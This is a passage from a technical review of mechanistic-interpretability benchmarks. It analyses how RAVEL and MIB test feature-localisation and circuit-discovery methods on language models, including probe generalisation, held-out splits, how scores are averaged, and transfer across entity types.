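The linear probes that Huang and colleagues trained alongside RLAP show how different the two tests are. The probes predict an attribute's value from the layer 7 residual stream at the entity's last token. The table gives their accuracy on the development data for nine of the 23 attributes.

| Attribute | Distinct values | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
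| Continent of a city | 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Gender of a laureate | 4 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Country of a city | 158 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Texture of an object | 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Language of a city | 159 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Latitude of a city | 122 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Gender bias of an occupation | 9 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Birth year of a laureate | 145 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Past tense of a verb | 986 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

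The probe is almost always correct on new templates for all 23 attributes, but its mean accuracy across those attributes is 0.43 on new entities.

The likely explanation is that a probe can memorise which entity has which value. In an invented model, Paris could be the vector (1, 0, 0), Tokyo (0, 1, 0) and Lima (0, 0, 1). A probe can learn to answer "Europe" when the first entry is large, "Asia" when the second is and "South America" when the third is. It will then be right about these three cities in any template that leaves their vectors roughly unchanged, but it has learned nothing about continents and has no basis for an answer about Nairobi.

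A probe on Llama2-7B has more than enough dimensions to do this, because the model's vectors have 4,096 entries and the filtered dataset has at most 800 entities of any type. If each entity had one fixed vector, and no vector were a weighted sum of the others, a linear classifier could fit any set of labels, even continents shuffled at random among the cities. In practice an entity's vector varies somewhat with the words before it, but the accuracies near 1.00 suggest that it does not vary enough to cause many errors.

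An accuracy of 1.00 for birth year on new templates is very weak evidence that the model represents birth years systematically, because the probe may only have learned, for example, to recognise Marie Curie and output 1867. An accuracy of 0.96 for continent on new cities is much better evidence that the model represents continents systematically, because the probe has to use something that those cities share with the ones it was trained on.

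On new entities, the score of 0.75 for texture is less impressive than the 0.78 for country, because a probe that always gave the more common of the two textures would be right at least half the time. The 0.00 for past tense is close to inevitable, because a new verb's past tense is never among the training labels.

Interchange interventions do not have that last limit. A swap copies values from the source entity's own vector, so it can produce a past tense that never came up in training. On verbs it had not seen, the past-tense feature that DAS found changed the answer as intended in 92.0 percent of pairs. (Its Iso score was 11.9, so it also carried over most other facts about the verb.)

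A feature learned from interventions can still overfit the training entities, and the Cause scores suggest that this happens. DBM and MDBM only select neurons, and their Cause scores differ by less than a point between new entities and new templates. DAS and MDAS learn a subspace, which at 512 dimensions has about 2.1 million parameters and therefore far more room to fit particular entities. Their Cause scores are about 16 points lower on new entities than on new templates. RLAP also learns a subspace, and its score is 7 points lower on new entities.

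For some attributes the gap is much wider. The MDAS feature for a laureate's country of birth has a Cause score of 72.8 when the laureates are familiar and 28.0 when they are new. The scores for an object's colour are 61.5 and 19.8. Memorisation would explain these gaps, though Huang and colleagues did not test for it directly. A control with shuffled labels would help. If a method scored well on new templates after training on random countries, its score with the real countries would be much weaker evidence that it had located the attribute.

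### Words before the entity and words after it

The Context split has another limit, which follows from Llama2-7B's left-to-right design rather than from any experiment. Call the text before the entity the prefix p, the entity e, and the text after it the suffix s. At layer ℓ, the vector at the entity's last token is

h_ℓ = g_ℓ(p, e)

where g_ℓ stands for everything the model computes up to that layer. The suffix s does not appear, because the vector cannot depend on later words.

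Two of RAVEL's templates for laureates are "name: {E}, country:" and "name: {E}, gender:". When the entity is Marie Curie, the vector at the last token of her name is exactly the same in both templates, at every layer. The same holds for two templates that ask for the same attribute and differ only after the entity. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe gets the same input in training and testing, so its success on the test template is no evidence of generalisation.

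For an intervention, a new suffix in the base input does test whether the rest of the model uses the changed vector. It may not, because if the researcher swaps the feature at layer 16, the model has already had 15 layers in which to copy information from the original Paris vector to the words after "Paris". Depending on the wording, the model might fetch the continent after the swap and use the new value, or fetch it before the swap and still output "Europe".

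The suffix has no effect in the source input. The researcher records the vector at "Tokyo", so "Tokyo is a large city" gives the same value as "Tokyo" alone. One worked example in Huang and colleagues' code repository has a source that ends at the city, "in what is now southern Vancouver".

A new prefix, by contrast, can change the entity's vector. In *mib ravel*, the version of the dataset prepared for MIB, the label for Durango is Mexico after the example "Rio de Janeiro is in Brazil" but Colorado after "Rome is in Italy". Both places have a Durango, and the labels appear to be a model's own answers. The example city must have influenced the answer, either through Durango's vector or because later tokens attended to the example directly.

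*mib ravel* has 64 templates for three attributes, and its country prompts use 22 of them. All 22 have text before the city, and that text is different in each. Eleven open with a worked example in JSON, such as `[{"city": "Toronto", "country": "Canada"}`, and nine with one in plain words, such as "city to country: Tokyo is in Japan." The other two are a JSON fragment that starts with `"lang": "English"}` and a JSON entry with no example.

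These country templates use only two wordings after the city, " is in" and the JSON equivalent. The concern about identical vectors therefore hardly arises, but the templates barely vary how the model has to use the vector. A researcher who held some of them out at random would mostly learn whether a country feature still works when the example changes from Toronto to Rome.

RAVEL includes more than these 22. Hugging Face's card for the original release gives the template "{E} is a city in the country of", which has nothing before the city. But nearly all the sample templates in Huang and colleagues' paper have some text before the entity, and for verbs that text can contain the entire question. The past-tense template "write: wrote; look: looked; {E}:" and the third-person template "tell: tells; create: creates; {E}:" both have only a colon after the verb, so the model can infer which form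 to give only from the examples before it.

The templates that ask for a city's language vary more in the text that follows the city's name. They include "People in {E} usually speak", "The official language of {E} is", and JSON entries that label the answer "lang", "language" or "official language". All seven methods also have a lower Cause score for language with new templates than with new cities. MDAS's score for language is 51.7 with new cities and 20.0 with new templates, while its score for country rises from 65.6 with new cities to 70.7 with new templates.

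The greater variety may explain the difference, but the scoring may too. The worked examples give the language of a Chinese city as "Chinese", "Mandarin Chinese" or "Chinese, English", depending on the template. A successful swap could therefore produce an answer in a form that counts as wrong.

### Why early layers fail on new entities

The previous section noted that the country features MDAS finds in early layers fail on new cities. This is probably because an early vector mainly reflects the tokens of the city's name, before the model has added much information about the city. Training can still find directions that separate the French cities in the training data from the Japanese ones, but those directions may not work for the tokens of a new city's name.

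If that is right, early-layer features should do better on the Context split, where the cities appeared in training. The published curve by layer covers only the Entity split, so it doesn't show whether they do. But it suggests that someone who chooses a layer using only new templates could pick one where the feature works only for cities it was trained on.

At layer 7, a probe correctly predicts the country of 78 percent of new cities, but at layer 8 the MDAS country feature still has an Iso score of only about 0.5. The vector seems to contain a city's country several layers before a method can change the country without disturbing other facts.

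### Holding out both at once

RAVEL's two splits leave one combination untested.

| | Templates used in training | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| **Entities used in training** | training data | Context split |
| **New entities** | Entity split | neither split |

Each split has its own training data, so a method learns a separate feature for each. The feature tested on new templates was trained on every entity, and the one tested on new entities was trained on every template. No single feature is tested on both changes at once, although anyone who uses one outside the benchmark will usually encounter them together.

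The two existing scores do not determine the joint score. The country features found by MDAS have a Cause score of 65.6 on new cities and 70.7 on new templates. Suppose one feature had both scores, and it failed on a new city in a new template whenever either change alone would have made it fail. If the two kinds of failure never occurred on the same city–template pairs, the joint score would be 100 − 34.4 − 29.3 = 36.3. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 65.6. The true score could be below 36.3, because a feature might work under each change separately and still fail on the combination.

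A researcher could build the stricter test from the existing release, because Huang and colleagues publish the entity and template splits as separate files. The researcher would train on the training entities in the training templates, and test on the test entities in the test templates. Both base and source inputs would have to follow this split. Testing the same trained feature on new entities alone and on new templates alone would also show whether the combination is harder than the separate results suggest.

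The main drawback is having fewer prompts for training and testing. Training would use half the entities in half the templates, or a quarter of all prompts. The joint test would use a quarter of the entities in a quarter of the templates, or a sixteenth of all prompts. For Llama2-7B's 800 cities and 90 templates, that leaves about 18,000 prompts for training and 4,500 for testing. For its 400 occupations and 30 templates, it leaves about 750 for testing.

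It is unclear whether any later benchmark that reuses RAVEL, such as MIB by Mueller and colleagues, tests new entities in new templates.

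## Whether one method wins for every entity type

MDAS has the highest overall RAVEL score, which is an average over five entity types, but it comes first on only three of them. The table gives Huang and colleagues' Disentangle scores for each type on the Entity split.

| Method | City | Nobel laureate | Verb | Physical object | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 38.7 | 36.0 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 38.1 |
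| SAE | 52.8 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 41.1 |
| RLAP | 48.9 | 55.8 | 41.9 | 50.6 | 46.9 |
| DBM | 56.8 | 57.8 | 43.4 | 54.4 | 48.3 |
| DAS | 62.1 | 55.5 | **51.8** | **61.1** | 51.8 |
| MDBM | 61.8 | 52.3 | 47.1 | 56.7 | 50.8 |
| MDAS | **73.4** | **60.8** | 49.5 | 60.9 | **56.0** |

PCA comes last for every entity type and is the only method whose rank never changes. DAS leads on verbs and, narrowly, on physical objects. About 60 percent of MDAS's overall lead over DAS comes from cities. Without cities, MDAS would average about 57 and DAS about 55.

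### Which gaps are large enough to read

Each method was run only once, so there is no published measure of how much the scores would vary, but part of that variation can be roughly estimated. All the published Cause scores for the size of physical objects are whole or half percentages, which suggests that each comes from about 200 test pairs. With 200 pairs, a score of 24 has a standard error of about 3 points. Averaging over attributes probably reduces the error in a type's Disentangle score to around one point, but this estimate excludes random variation from training.

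On this basis, DAS's lead of 0.2 over MDAS on objects and RLAP's lead of 0.3 over DAS on laureates are too small to distinguish from noise. DAS's lead of 2.3 on verbs is doubtful, but MDAS's lead of 11.3 on cities is far too large to be noise.

On the Context split, which gives a partial check, MDAS again leads clearly on cities, laureates and occupations. It is now ahead of DAS on objects (73.4 against 71.5), and the two are level on verbs (53.8 against 53.9). So by this measure MDAS is probably the best of the seven methods on three types, while objects and verbs have no clear winner.

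DAS ranks fourth on laureates, behind DBM and RLAP, because of its scores on two attributes, year of birth and year of the award. No method can change a new laureate's birth year, and the highest Cause score is 2.3. DBM's features for the two years have Cause scores of 0.3 and 0.7, but they barely affect other attributes, so their Disentangle scores are 49 and 46. DAS also fails to change the years but disturbs other attributes more, so it scores 38 and 31. On the other three attributes (field, gender and country of birth), DAS averages 69.6, DBM 64.5 and RLAP 63.3.

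### Verbs, and the trouble with the average

The verb scores are the clearest case of two methods reaching similar averages by opposite routes.

| Attribute | DAS Iso | DAS Cause | MDAS Iso | MDAS Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 90.3 | 12.0 | 97.6 | 6.5 |
| Past tense | 11.9 | 92.0 | 88.4 | 1.2 |
| Pronunciation | 89.4 | 19.5 | 89.5 | 25.0 |
| Third-person singular | 13.6 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 2.5 |
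| Mean | 51.3 | 52.3 | 90.2 | 8.8 |

Suppose the base verb is "look" and the source verb is "write". After DAS's past-tense feature is swapped, the model nearly always gives "wrote" as the past tense, as it should. But when the prompt asks for the third-person form, the model rarely still gives "looks", and presumably gives "writes", so the swap has in effect replaced the whole verb. Swapping MDAS's past-tense feature leaves "looks" unchanged, but it also leaves "looked" unchanged. MDAS has a mean Iso of 90.2 and a mean Cause of 8.8 because swapping its features barely changes anything.

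Of the four features DAS found for verbs, two replace the verb and the other two do very little. DAS's means are therefore misleading too, because they suggest features that half succeed at both tasks.

This may be because Llama2-7B has no separate representation of the past tense at that point. The vector might identify only the verb, and the model might compute "looked" or "looks" only when a prompt requires it. In that case, no method could transfer the past tense without also transferring the third-person form.

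Results from a newer model count against this as a general rule. Sun and colleagues tested only the past tense and the third-person form, using Llama3-8B. MDAS scored 74.3 on Cause and 79.6 on Iso, while HyperDAS scored 93.0 and 98.9. The test prompts were new, but nearly all the verbs also appeared in training, so these results show that a method can separate the two forms for familiar verbs, but not that the same feature would work on new ones.

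The plain average of Cause and Iso hides the difference, because it is about 50 for an empty feature, for a feature that replaces everything, and for any mixture of the two. The harmonic mean, 2 × Cause × Iso / (Cause + Iso), is near zero whenever either score is. The next table gives the harmonic mean for the three methods that do best on it, calculated from each attribute's published scores on the Entity split and then averaged over attributes.

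| Entity type | DAS | MDBM | MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 59 | 61 | 69 |
| Nobel laureate | 42 | 44 | 42 |
| Verb | 24 | 38 | 15 |
| Physical object | 51 | 53 | 47 |
| Occupation | 47 | 47 | 38 |
| Mean | 45 | 49 | 42 |

MDAS now leads only on cities, and MDBM, which came fourth on verbs under the plain average, now leads on verbs by a wide margin. The overall ranking therefore depends on how the scores are averaged as well as on the methods. This doesn't show that MDBM is better, because Huang and colleagues chose every method's settings to maximise the plain average, and MDAS might do much better with settings chosen for a harmonic mean.

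*SAEBench* and *C²R* (2026) still report the plain average of Cause and Iso as the final RAVEL score. *C²R* proposes an extra training penalty for sparse autoencoders and finds that the score stays about the same with it. The score could also stay the same if an autoencoder's latents went from having too little effect to having too much, so separate Cause and Iso figures would have been more informative.

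### Why the order changes between types

Comparing MDAS with DAS for each entity type shows where the extra isolation term in the MDAS loss helps or hurts, although the two methods may also use features of different sizes.

| Entity type | Iso, DAS to MDAS | Cause, DAS to MDAS | Change in Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 51.3 to 89.8 | 73.0 to 57.1 | +11.3 |
| Nobel laureate | 74.3 to 87.6 | 36.6 to 34.0 | +5.3 |
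| Occupation | 64.9 to 83.4 | 38.7 to 28.5 | +4.2 |
| Physical object | 84.0 to 88.0 | 38.1 to 33.9 | −0.2 |
| Verb | 51.3 to 90.2 | 52.3 to 8.8 | −2.3 |

On objects, DAS already leaves most other attributes unchanged, so there is little for the extra term in MDAS to improve. Cities and verbs start with the same poor Iso score under DAS and improve by the same amount under MDAS, but Cause falls by 16 points on cities and 44 on verbs. MDAS wins when an attribute is entangled with others but can still be separated from them.

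The number of values an attribute can take is only loosely related to how easy the attribute is to change. That number varies widely, from six continents for cities to 986 past tenses for the 986 verbs. On new entities, MDAS's feature for timezone, which has 267 values, has a Cause score of 62.4, while its feature for the size of an object, which has four values, has a Cause score of 19.5.

It seems to matter more whether an unseen entity's vector contains information about the right value that training could learn to use. Huang and colleagues' linear probes give a rough measure of this. Across the 23 attributes, a probe's accuracy on new entities correlates with MDAS's Cause score at about 0.66. Probe accuracy averages 0.75 on the attributes of objects and 0.01 on those of verbs.

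The largest exceptions probably come from how the benchmark labels the values. The probe for an occupation's gender bias is right only 17 percent of the time, yet MDAS's Cause score is 70.0. The nine labels include "he", "his" and "male", and the right one depends on the prompt's wording. A probe on the occupation's vector has little access to that wording.

Latitude is similar. The probe has to choose among 122 labels and gets 18 percent right. Gurnee and Tegmark (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, 2023) instead treated latitude and longitude as numbers, and trained linear probes on the same model, Llama2-7B, to predict them for places around the world. Their probes explained 88 percent of the variance for places not used in training. The vector evidently contains a good deal of information about a city's location, even though a classifier usually can't recover the right whole number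 from it.

Predictability also varies by type outside RAVEL. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes for each relation on 80 percent of the entities and tested them on the rest. It scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right answer comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. At the best layer, the mean score across models was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films.

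Some pairs of attributes are hard to separate with every method tested. Huang and colleagues find that intervening on a feature for a city's country also tends to change its language, and that intervening on a feature for latitude tends to change longitude. All five supervised methods have trouble with these pairs despite their different training objectives, so the entanglement is probably in the model. However, all five look for neurons or linear subspaces at one token, so a method without those limits might still separate the pairs. Mueller and colleagues likewise find that country is harder to isolate than continent or language for each of the five methods they test. HyperDAS can use a different subspace for every attribute, but the ones it finds for latitude and longitude are very similar.

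Name length looks like a minor factor in how well methods do on each entity type. Laureates have long names that span several tokens, while verbs are single words. If intervening only at the last token were the main difficulty, HyperDAS, which can pick other tokens, should improve most over MDAS on laureates. On Llama3-8B, its Disentangle score is about 19 points higher than that of MDAS on verbs and 15 points higher on cities, but only half a point higher on laureates.

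Layer depth is harder to rule out as an explanation. Huang and colleagues' appendix indicates that the city scores come from layer 16 and the others from layer 7. If so, the choice of layer could account for some of the apparent difference between cities and verbs.

### Whether a feature learned on one type works on another

RAVEL trains and tests every feature within one entity type. It can show that a method does well on cities and badly on verbs, but not whether a country feature learned on cities also works for people. The data would allow such a test, since cities have a country and laureates have a country of birth, but the published experiments don't include one.

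Sun and colleagues also ran a weaker test, training a single HyperDAS network on all five types together. Its mean Disentangle score was 80.7, compared with 84.7 for five separate networks. It did better on occupations and worse on the other four types. When they required the networks to treat base and source alike, the separate networks scored 76.9 and the single one scored 54.8, with a mean Cause score of 12. Neither result measures transfer, because the single network saw every type in training. It also reads a description of the attribute, so it could have learned a separate subspace for each type.

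The most direct evidence on transfer comes from work on relations, such as the one between a landmark and its country. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) showed that for many relations a simple function approximates what the model does between reading the subject and giving the answer:

f(s) = Ws + b

Here s is the subject's vector, W is a matrix and b is a vector, with W and b both fitted for that relation. The model's output layer then turns f(s) into a word. For the relation between a city and its country, f should turn the vector for Paris into one that the output layer turns into "France".

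Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, took a decoder fitted on one relation and applied it to the subjects of every other relation. They began with 47 relations and then built a set of 79 that deliberately included overlaps, such as several relations that all have a country as the answer. The score is the share of subjects for which the decoder gives the right first token. (They call this faithfulness, but it isn't the circuit measure of the same name.)

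Decoders often worked on subjects of another type when the answers were of the same kind. Relations whose answers are countries formed a block in which a decoder fitted on one relation also worked on others, although their subjects included cities, landmarks, foods and personal names. Scores were zero between blocks that shared no property. Christ and colleagues conclude that a decoder mostly extracts a property such as "country" from the subject, whatever its type, rather than decoding a specific relation such as "city in country". The same blocks appeared in all three models they tested, GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

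The gender relations formed two groups, although Christ and colleagues had expected one. The first contained the relations for personal characteristics, university degrees and occupations, whose decoders scored around 0.65 on each other's subjects. The second contained relations about named people, such as actors, athletes, authors and scientists. RAVEL has an attribute of each kind, the gender of a laureate and the gender bias of an occupation, so a feature learned on one might well fail on the other. Christ and colleagues had also grouped several relations because they all seemed to involve age, but none of those decoders transferred.

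The gender scores are weaker evidence of transfer than the country block, which has many possible answers. The only gender answers are "man" and "woman", so a decoder that always gave the more common one would score at least 0.5. The three gender relations also have just 30, 38 and 19 subjects. Transfer can also have a trivial cause, as when a decoder for the first letter of a word works well on superlatives, probably because "fast" and "fastest" start with the same token.

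A failure to transfer can also be misleading, because some subjects are hard to decode with any linear function. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) finds that, in OLMo-3-7B, a decoder for a country's capital agrees with the model's own answer 87.5 percent of the time, while one for a person's father agrees 7.5 percent of the time. It also builds a readout of what the model is likely to output about an entity, without specifying the relation. Across 28 relations, the decoders' accuracy correlates at 0.74 with how highly this readout ranks the model's answer. Much of the difference between relations may therefore come from the entities involved. A transferred feature needs comparing with one trained on the new type, since both could fail if the new type's entities are hard to decode.

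Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether their probes for location and date generalise across entity types. Each dataset mixes several kinds of entity, such as cities, buildings and natural features like lakes in the world dataset. They trained a probe without one kind of entity and then tested it on that kind. The error for a lake is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to the lake's true location than the lake's own predicted location is, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

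| Dataset | Llama2-7B, kind included | Llama2-7B, kind left out | Llama2-70B, kind included | Llama2-70B, kind left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.120 | 0.151 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | 0.206 | 0.262 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.313 | 0.367 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Entertainment | 0.224 | 0.305 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
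| Headlines | 0.199 | 0.289 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The probes lose some accuracy on a new kind of entity, but their error stays well below chance. The loss on the 70B model is largest for the entertainment dataset (songs, films and books). The probe still puts these works in roughly the right order, so Gurnee and Tegmark suspect it mostly gets the overall offset wrong, since the three kinds have different typical dates.

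It is less certain that location is what transfers. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe might then learn each country's coordinates from its training data. Such a probe could be trained on cities and still work on lakes, even if the model did not represent latitude. When they left whole countries out of training, the error on Llama2-7B rose from 0.071 to 0.170, which is still far from chance. For New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.331 to 0.473, which is close to chance. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-examines published probes against what simpler features could achieve, reaches a similar conclusion about the New York result.

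Probes and decoders like these only read information out of a model, whereas Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) intervened on Gemma 2 in *Do I Know This Entity?*. Using basketball players, films, cities and songs, they looked for sparse autoencoder latents that are active when the model knows facts about an entity, or when it doesn't. For each latent and entity type, they computed how much more often the latent was active on unknown entities than on known ones, then kept the latent whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They selected a latent for known entities in the same way, with the difference reversed.

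They then asked the 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown entities while adding the "unknown" latent's direction to its activations. The model refused to answer almost every time for all four entity types. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

One direction can therefore have the same effect on several types of entity. But Ferrando and colleagues selected this direction because it worked on all four types, so no type was held out to test it. Whether the model knows an entity also differs from properties such as country or gender, because it has no specific value to transfer from one entity to another.

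A direct test would be to train a country feature on cities with MDAS and then swap it between laureates. If the source prompt is about a laureate born in Japan and the base prompt is about Marie Curie's country of birth, the model should answer "Japan" and still give her field and gender correctly. The researcher would need to compare the city feature with one trained on laureates and with a random subspace of the same size. The country-of-birth feature that MDAS learns from laureates has a Cause score of only 28.0 on new laureates, so the city feature could score much lower on laureates than on cities and still match it.

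## Whether other benchmarks and other models give the same ranking

RAVEL's ranking comes from one model, Llama2-7B, and one kind of task, recalling facts. Most of the evidence on whether the ranking holds for other models and tasks comes from MIB, which Mueller and colleagues built to compare methods on the same tasks across several models.

### What MIB measures

MIB's circuit track evaluates methods that rank a model's connections by importance. It measures the faithfulness of circuits built from the top-ranked connections. The feature track evaluates methods that look for a feature carrying a given variable, and it tests them with interchange interventions, as RAVEL does.

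Both tracks use four tasks: the Mary and John task (usually called indirect object identification), arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states, and ARC, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two because researchers had studied them heavily, and the last two because researchers had not. The feature track adds RAVEL's country, continent and language attributes for cities.

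The models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). GPT-2 small can only do the Mary and John task, and only Llama is used for the arithmetic circuits. That leaves eleven combinations of model and task in the circuit track.

Each base input has fixed counterfactuals, so no method can gain from easier pairs. For circuits in the Mary and John task, the counterfactual adds a third person. For example, if Nick and John are at a car dealership and Nick offers someone a nail, in the counterfactual Bob offers it, so there is no right answer.

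Faithfulness depends on the size of the circuit, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and combine the results in two ways. Here f(C_k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the connections.

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. If a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, its CPR rises but its CMD gets worse.

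Large circuits dominate both scores. Half the area lies between the last two sizes, 50 and 100 percent of the connections, and circuits below 10 percent account for a tenth of it. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75 and a CPR of about 0.25, the values the formulas give if a circuit recovers nothing at 50 percent and everything at 100 percent. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at 1 percent and everything from 2 percent upwards, its CMD would be about 0.015. So a gap of 0.01 between two good methods could reflect a large difference between their smallest circuits, or it could be noise.

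### What the test sets hold out

MIB has a public test set and a private one, which researchers can use only by submitting their results to a leaderboard. According to the paper's main text, the private set for the Mary and John task has new names and objects. In the appendix, Mueller and colleagues report that they split 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into four separate groups for training, validation, public testing and private testing. If the groups are equal, each has about eleven templates.

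Both test sets therefore hold out the templates and everything that fills them, a combination that RAVEL's two splits don't test. The leading circuit method has CMD scores of 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01 on the four models in the public set, and the same four scores in the private set. So the importance scores it learned from one group of templates work on two others. But all the templates have the same structure, in which the first clause introduces two people and the second has one of them give something away. There is also no published score on the training templates, so we can't tell how much worse, if at all, the method does on the held-out ones.

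The other tasks provide less evidence about generalisation. The arithmetic task uses six wordings for every pair of numbers, but Mueller and colleagues do not describe holding out any of the wordings. The colour task has one basic question format and only 50 questions in each test set. For RAVEL, the paper doesn't specify whether the test cities, the test templates or both are new.

### Circuit methods on different models

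The exact way to measure a connection's importance is to replace its value with the counterfactual one and see how much the logit difference changes. This takes a separate run of the model for every connection. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

estimated effect = (a_u − a′_u) × ∂m/∂a_v

Here a_u and a′_u are the outputs of the sending component on the base and counterfactual inputs, a_v is the input to the receiving component, and m is the logit difference. The estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes between the two inputs. Suppose m is the square of an activation that is 1 on the base input and 0 on the counterfactual. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimated effect is 2, but the true effect is 1. Integrated gradients average the slope over several points between the two inputs, which gives about 1 here. One version interpolates the model's input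 embeddings between the two inputs, and another interpolates the activations of each layer.

The table gives CMD on the public test set. The fourth column of scores is for information flow routes, a method that looks for components with similar outputs and inputs, without using interventions. The bottom row is calculated from the rows above it.

| Task and model | Edge attribution | Integrated gradients, inputs | Integrated gradients, activations | Information flow | Random |
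|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Mary and John, Qwen | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Mary and John, Gemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Mary and John, Llama | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Colour questions, Qwen | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Colour questions, Gemma | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
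| Colour questions, Llama | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| ARC (easy), Gemma | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| ARC (easy), Llama | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| ARC (challenge), Llama | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the inputs version of integrated gradients does best overall. It leads only narrowly on CMD, where plain edge attribution beats it on three of the six rows for colour questions and ARC, two of them on Llama. Its lead is clearer on CPR, where its mean is 1.56, compared with 1.30 for the activations version and 0.93 for edge attribution.

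The gradient methods all beat information flow on every row, but their order within the group is not stable. The activations version has a CMD of 0.04 for the easy ARC questions on Gemma and 0.30 on Llama. Exact patching of each connection has the best score for the Mary and John task on GPT-2 (0.02) but a poor one on Qwen (0.49). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow. It also measures each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

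A public competition produced even wider gaps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight circuit methods from three teams, all tested on MIB. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. On the Mary and John task, their method had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen, where random circuits score 0.72. Its CPR also fell, from 2.24 on GPT-2 to 0.35 on Qwen, so its Qwen circuits were bad by either measure.

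Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training examples and dropped connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. They also controlled the share of connections with positive effects and chose the final circuit by solving an optimisation problem. On the colour questions, their method had a CMD of 0.07 on Gemma and 0.45 on Llama. The Llama result may be a different kind of failure, because the method's CPR there was 1.22, higher than the 1.05 of integrated gradients on inputs. Circuits that overshoot the full model would produce both Llama scores, though a team may use different circuits for the two measures.

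Averaging the scores of several methods gave the highest CPR scores for the Mary and John task on GPT-2 and Qwen. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, but tested it only on those two models, the smallest in MIB. They say it is unclear whether the gains carry over to other models.

Small leads over the older methods call for some caution because Arad and colleagues present their results as private test scores, but their figures for the older methods match the public ones in MIB. They conclude that no method is a clear winner and that the best one seems to depend on the measure.

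### Feature methods on different models

The results from MIB's feature track are more stable. The track also removes one unfairness in RAVEL, which used a classifier to select the sparse autoencoder's latents and the principal components. MIB selects them using a mask trained on interventions, as in DBM. The table shows accuracy on RAVEL's cities, both as a mean over layers and for the best layer.

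| Method | Gemma continent | Gemma country | Gemma language | Llama continent | Llama country | Llama language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 / 85 | 57 / 67 | 62 / 70 | 75 / 83 | 58 / 64 | 63 / 70 |
| Mask on neurons (DBM) | 66 / 71 | 53 / 65 | 54 / 58 | 68 / 80 | 53 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| Mask on SAE latents | 64 / 72 | 49 / 56 | 53 / 59 | 64 / 72 | 50 / 57 | 55 / 57 |
| Mask on principal components | 63 / 70 | 47 / 53 | 50 / 56 | 62 / 74 | 48 / 54 | 53 / 57 |
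| Whole vector | 48 / 62 | 49 / 57 | 45 / 56 | 53 / 62 | 47 / 53 | 47 / 57 |

When scores are averaged over layers, DAS ranks first in all six columns, followed by neurons, SAE latents and principal components. Huang and colleagues found the same order for cities on Llama2-7B. This agreement is the best available evidence that the ranking holds across models, but it covers only one entity type and three attributes.

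An empty feature would score about 50 here, and the scores in the lower rows are close to that. MIB's DAS also differs from RAVEL's DAS. Half of MIB's base prompts are about another attribute, so if the training pairs have the same mixture, MIB's version is closer to RAVEL's MDAS.

DAS also ranks first on other tasks, with the highest mean score over layers in 19 of the 20 combinations of variable and model. The exception is the carried 1 in addition on Gemma, where every method scores near chance. SAE latents have a lower mean over layers than plain neurons in all 16 cases that include both. At the best layer, SAE latents sometimes score higher, but only by a point.

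Best-layer scores can also mislead. For the answer letter in the easy ARC questions on Gemma, DAS reaches 94 and swapping the whole vector reaches 100. But the model produces its answer directly from the vector at the last token of the last layer, so swapping all of it there has to work and doesn't locate anything useful.

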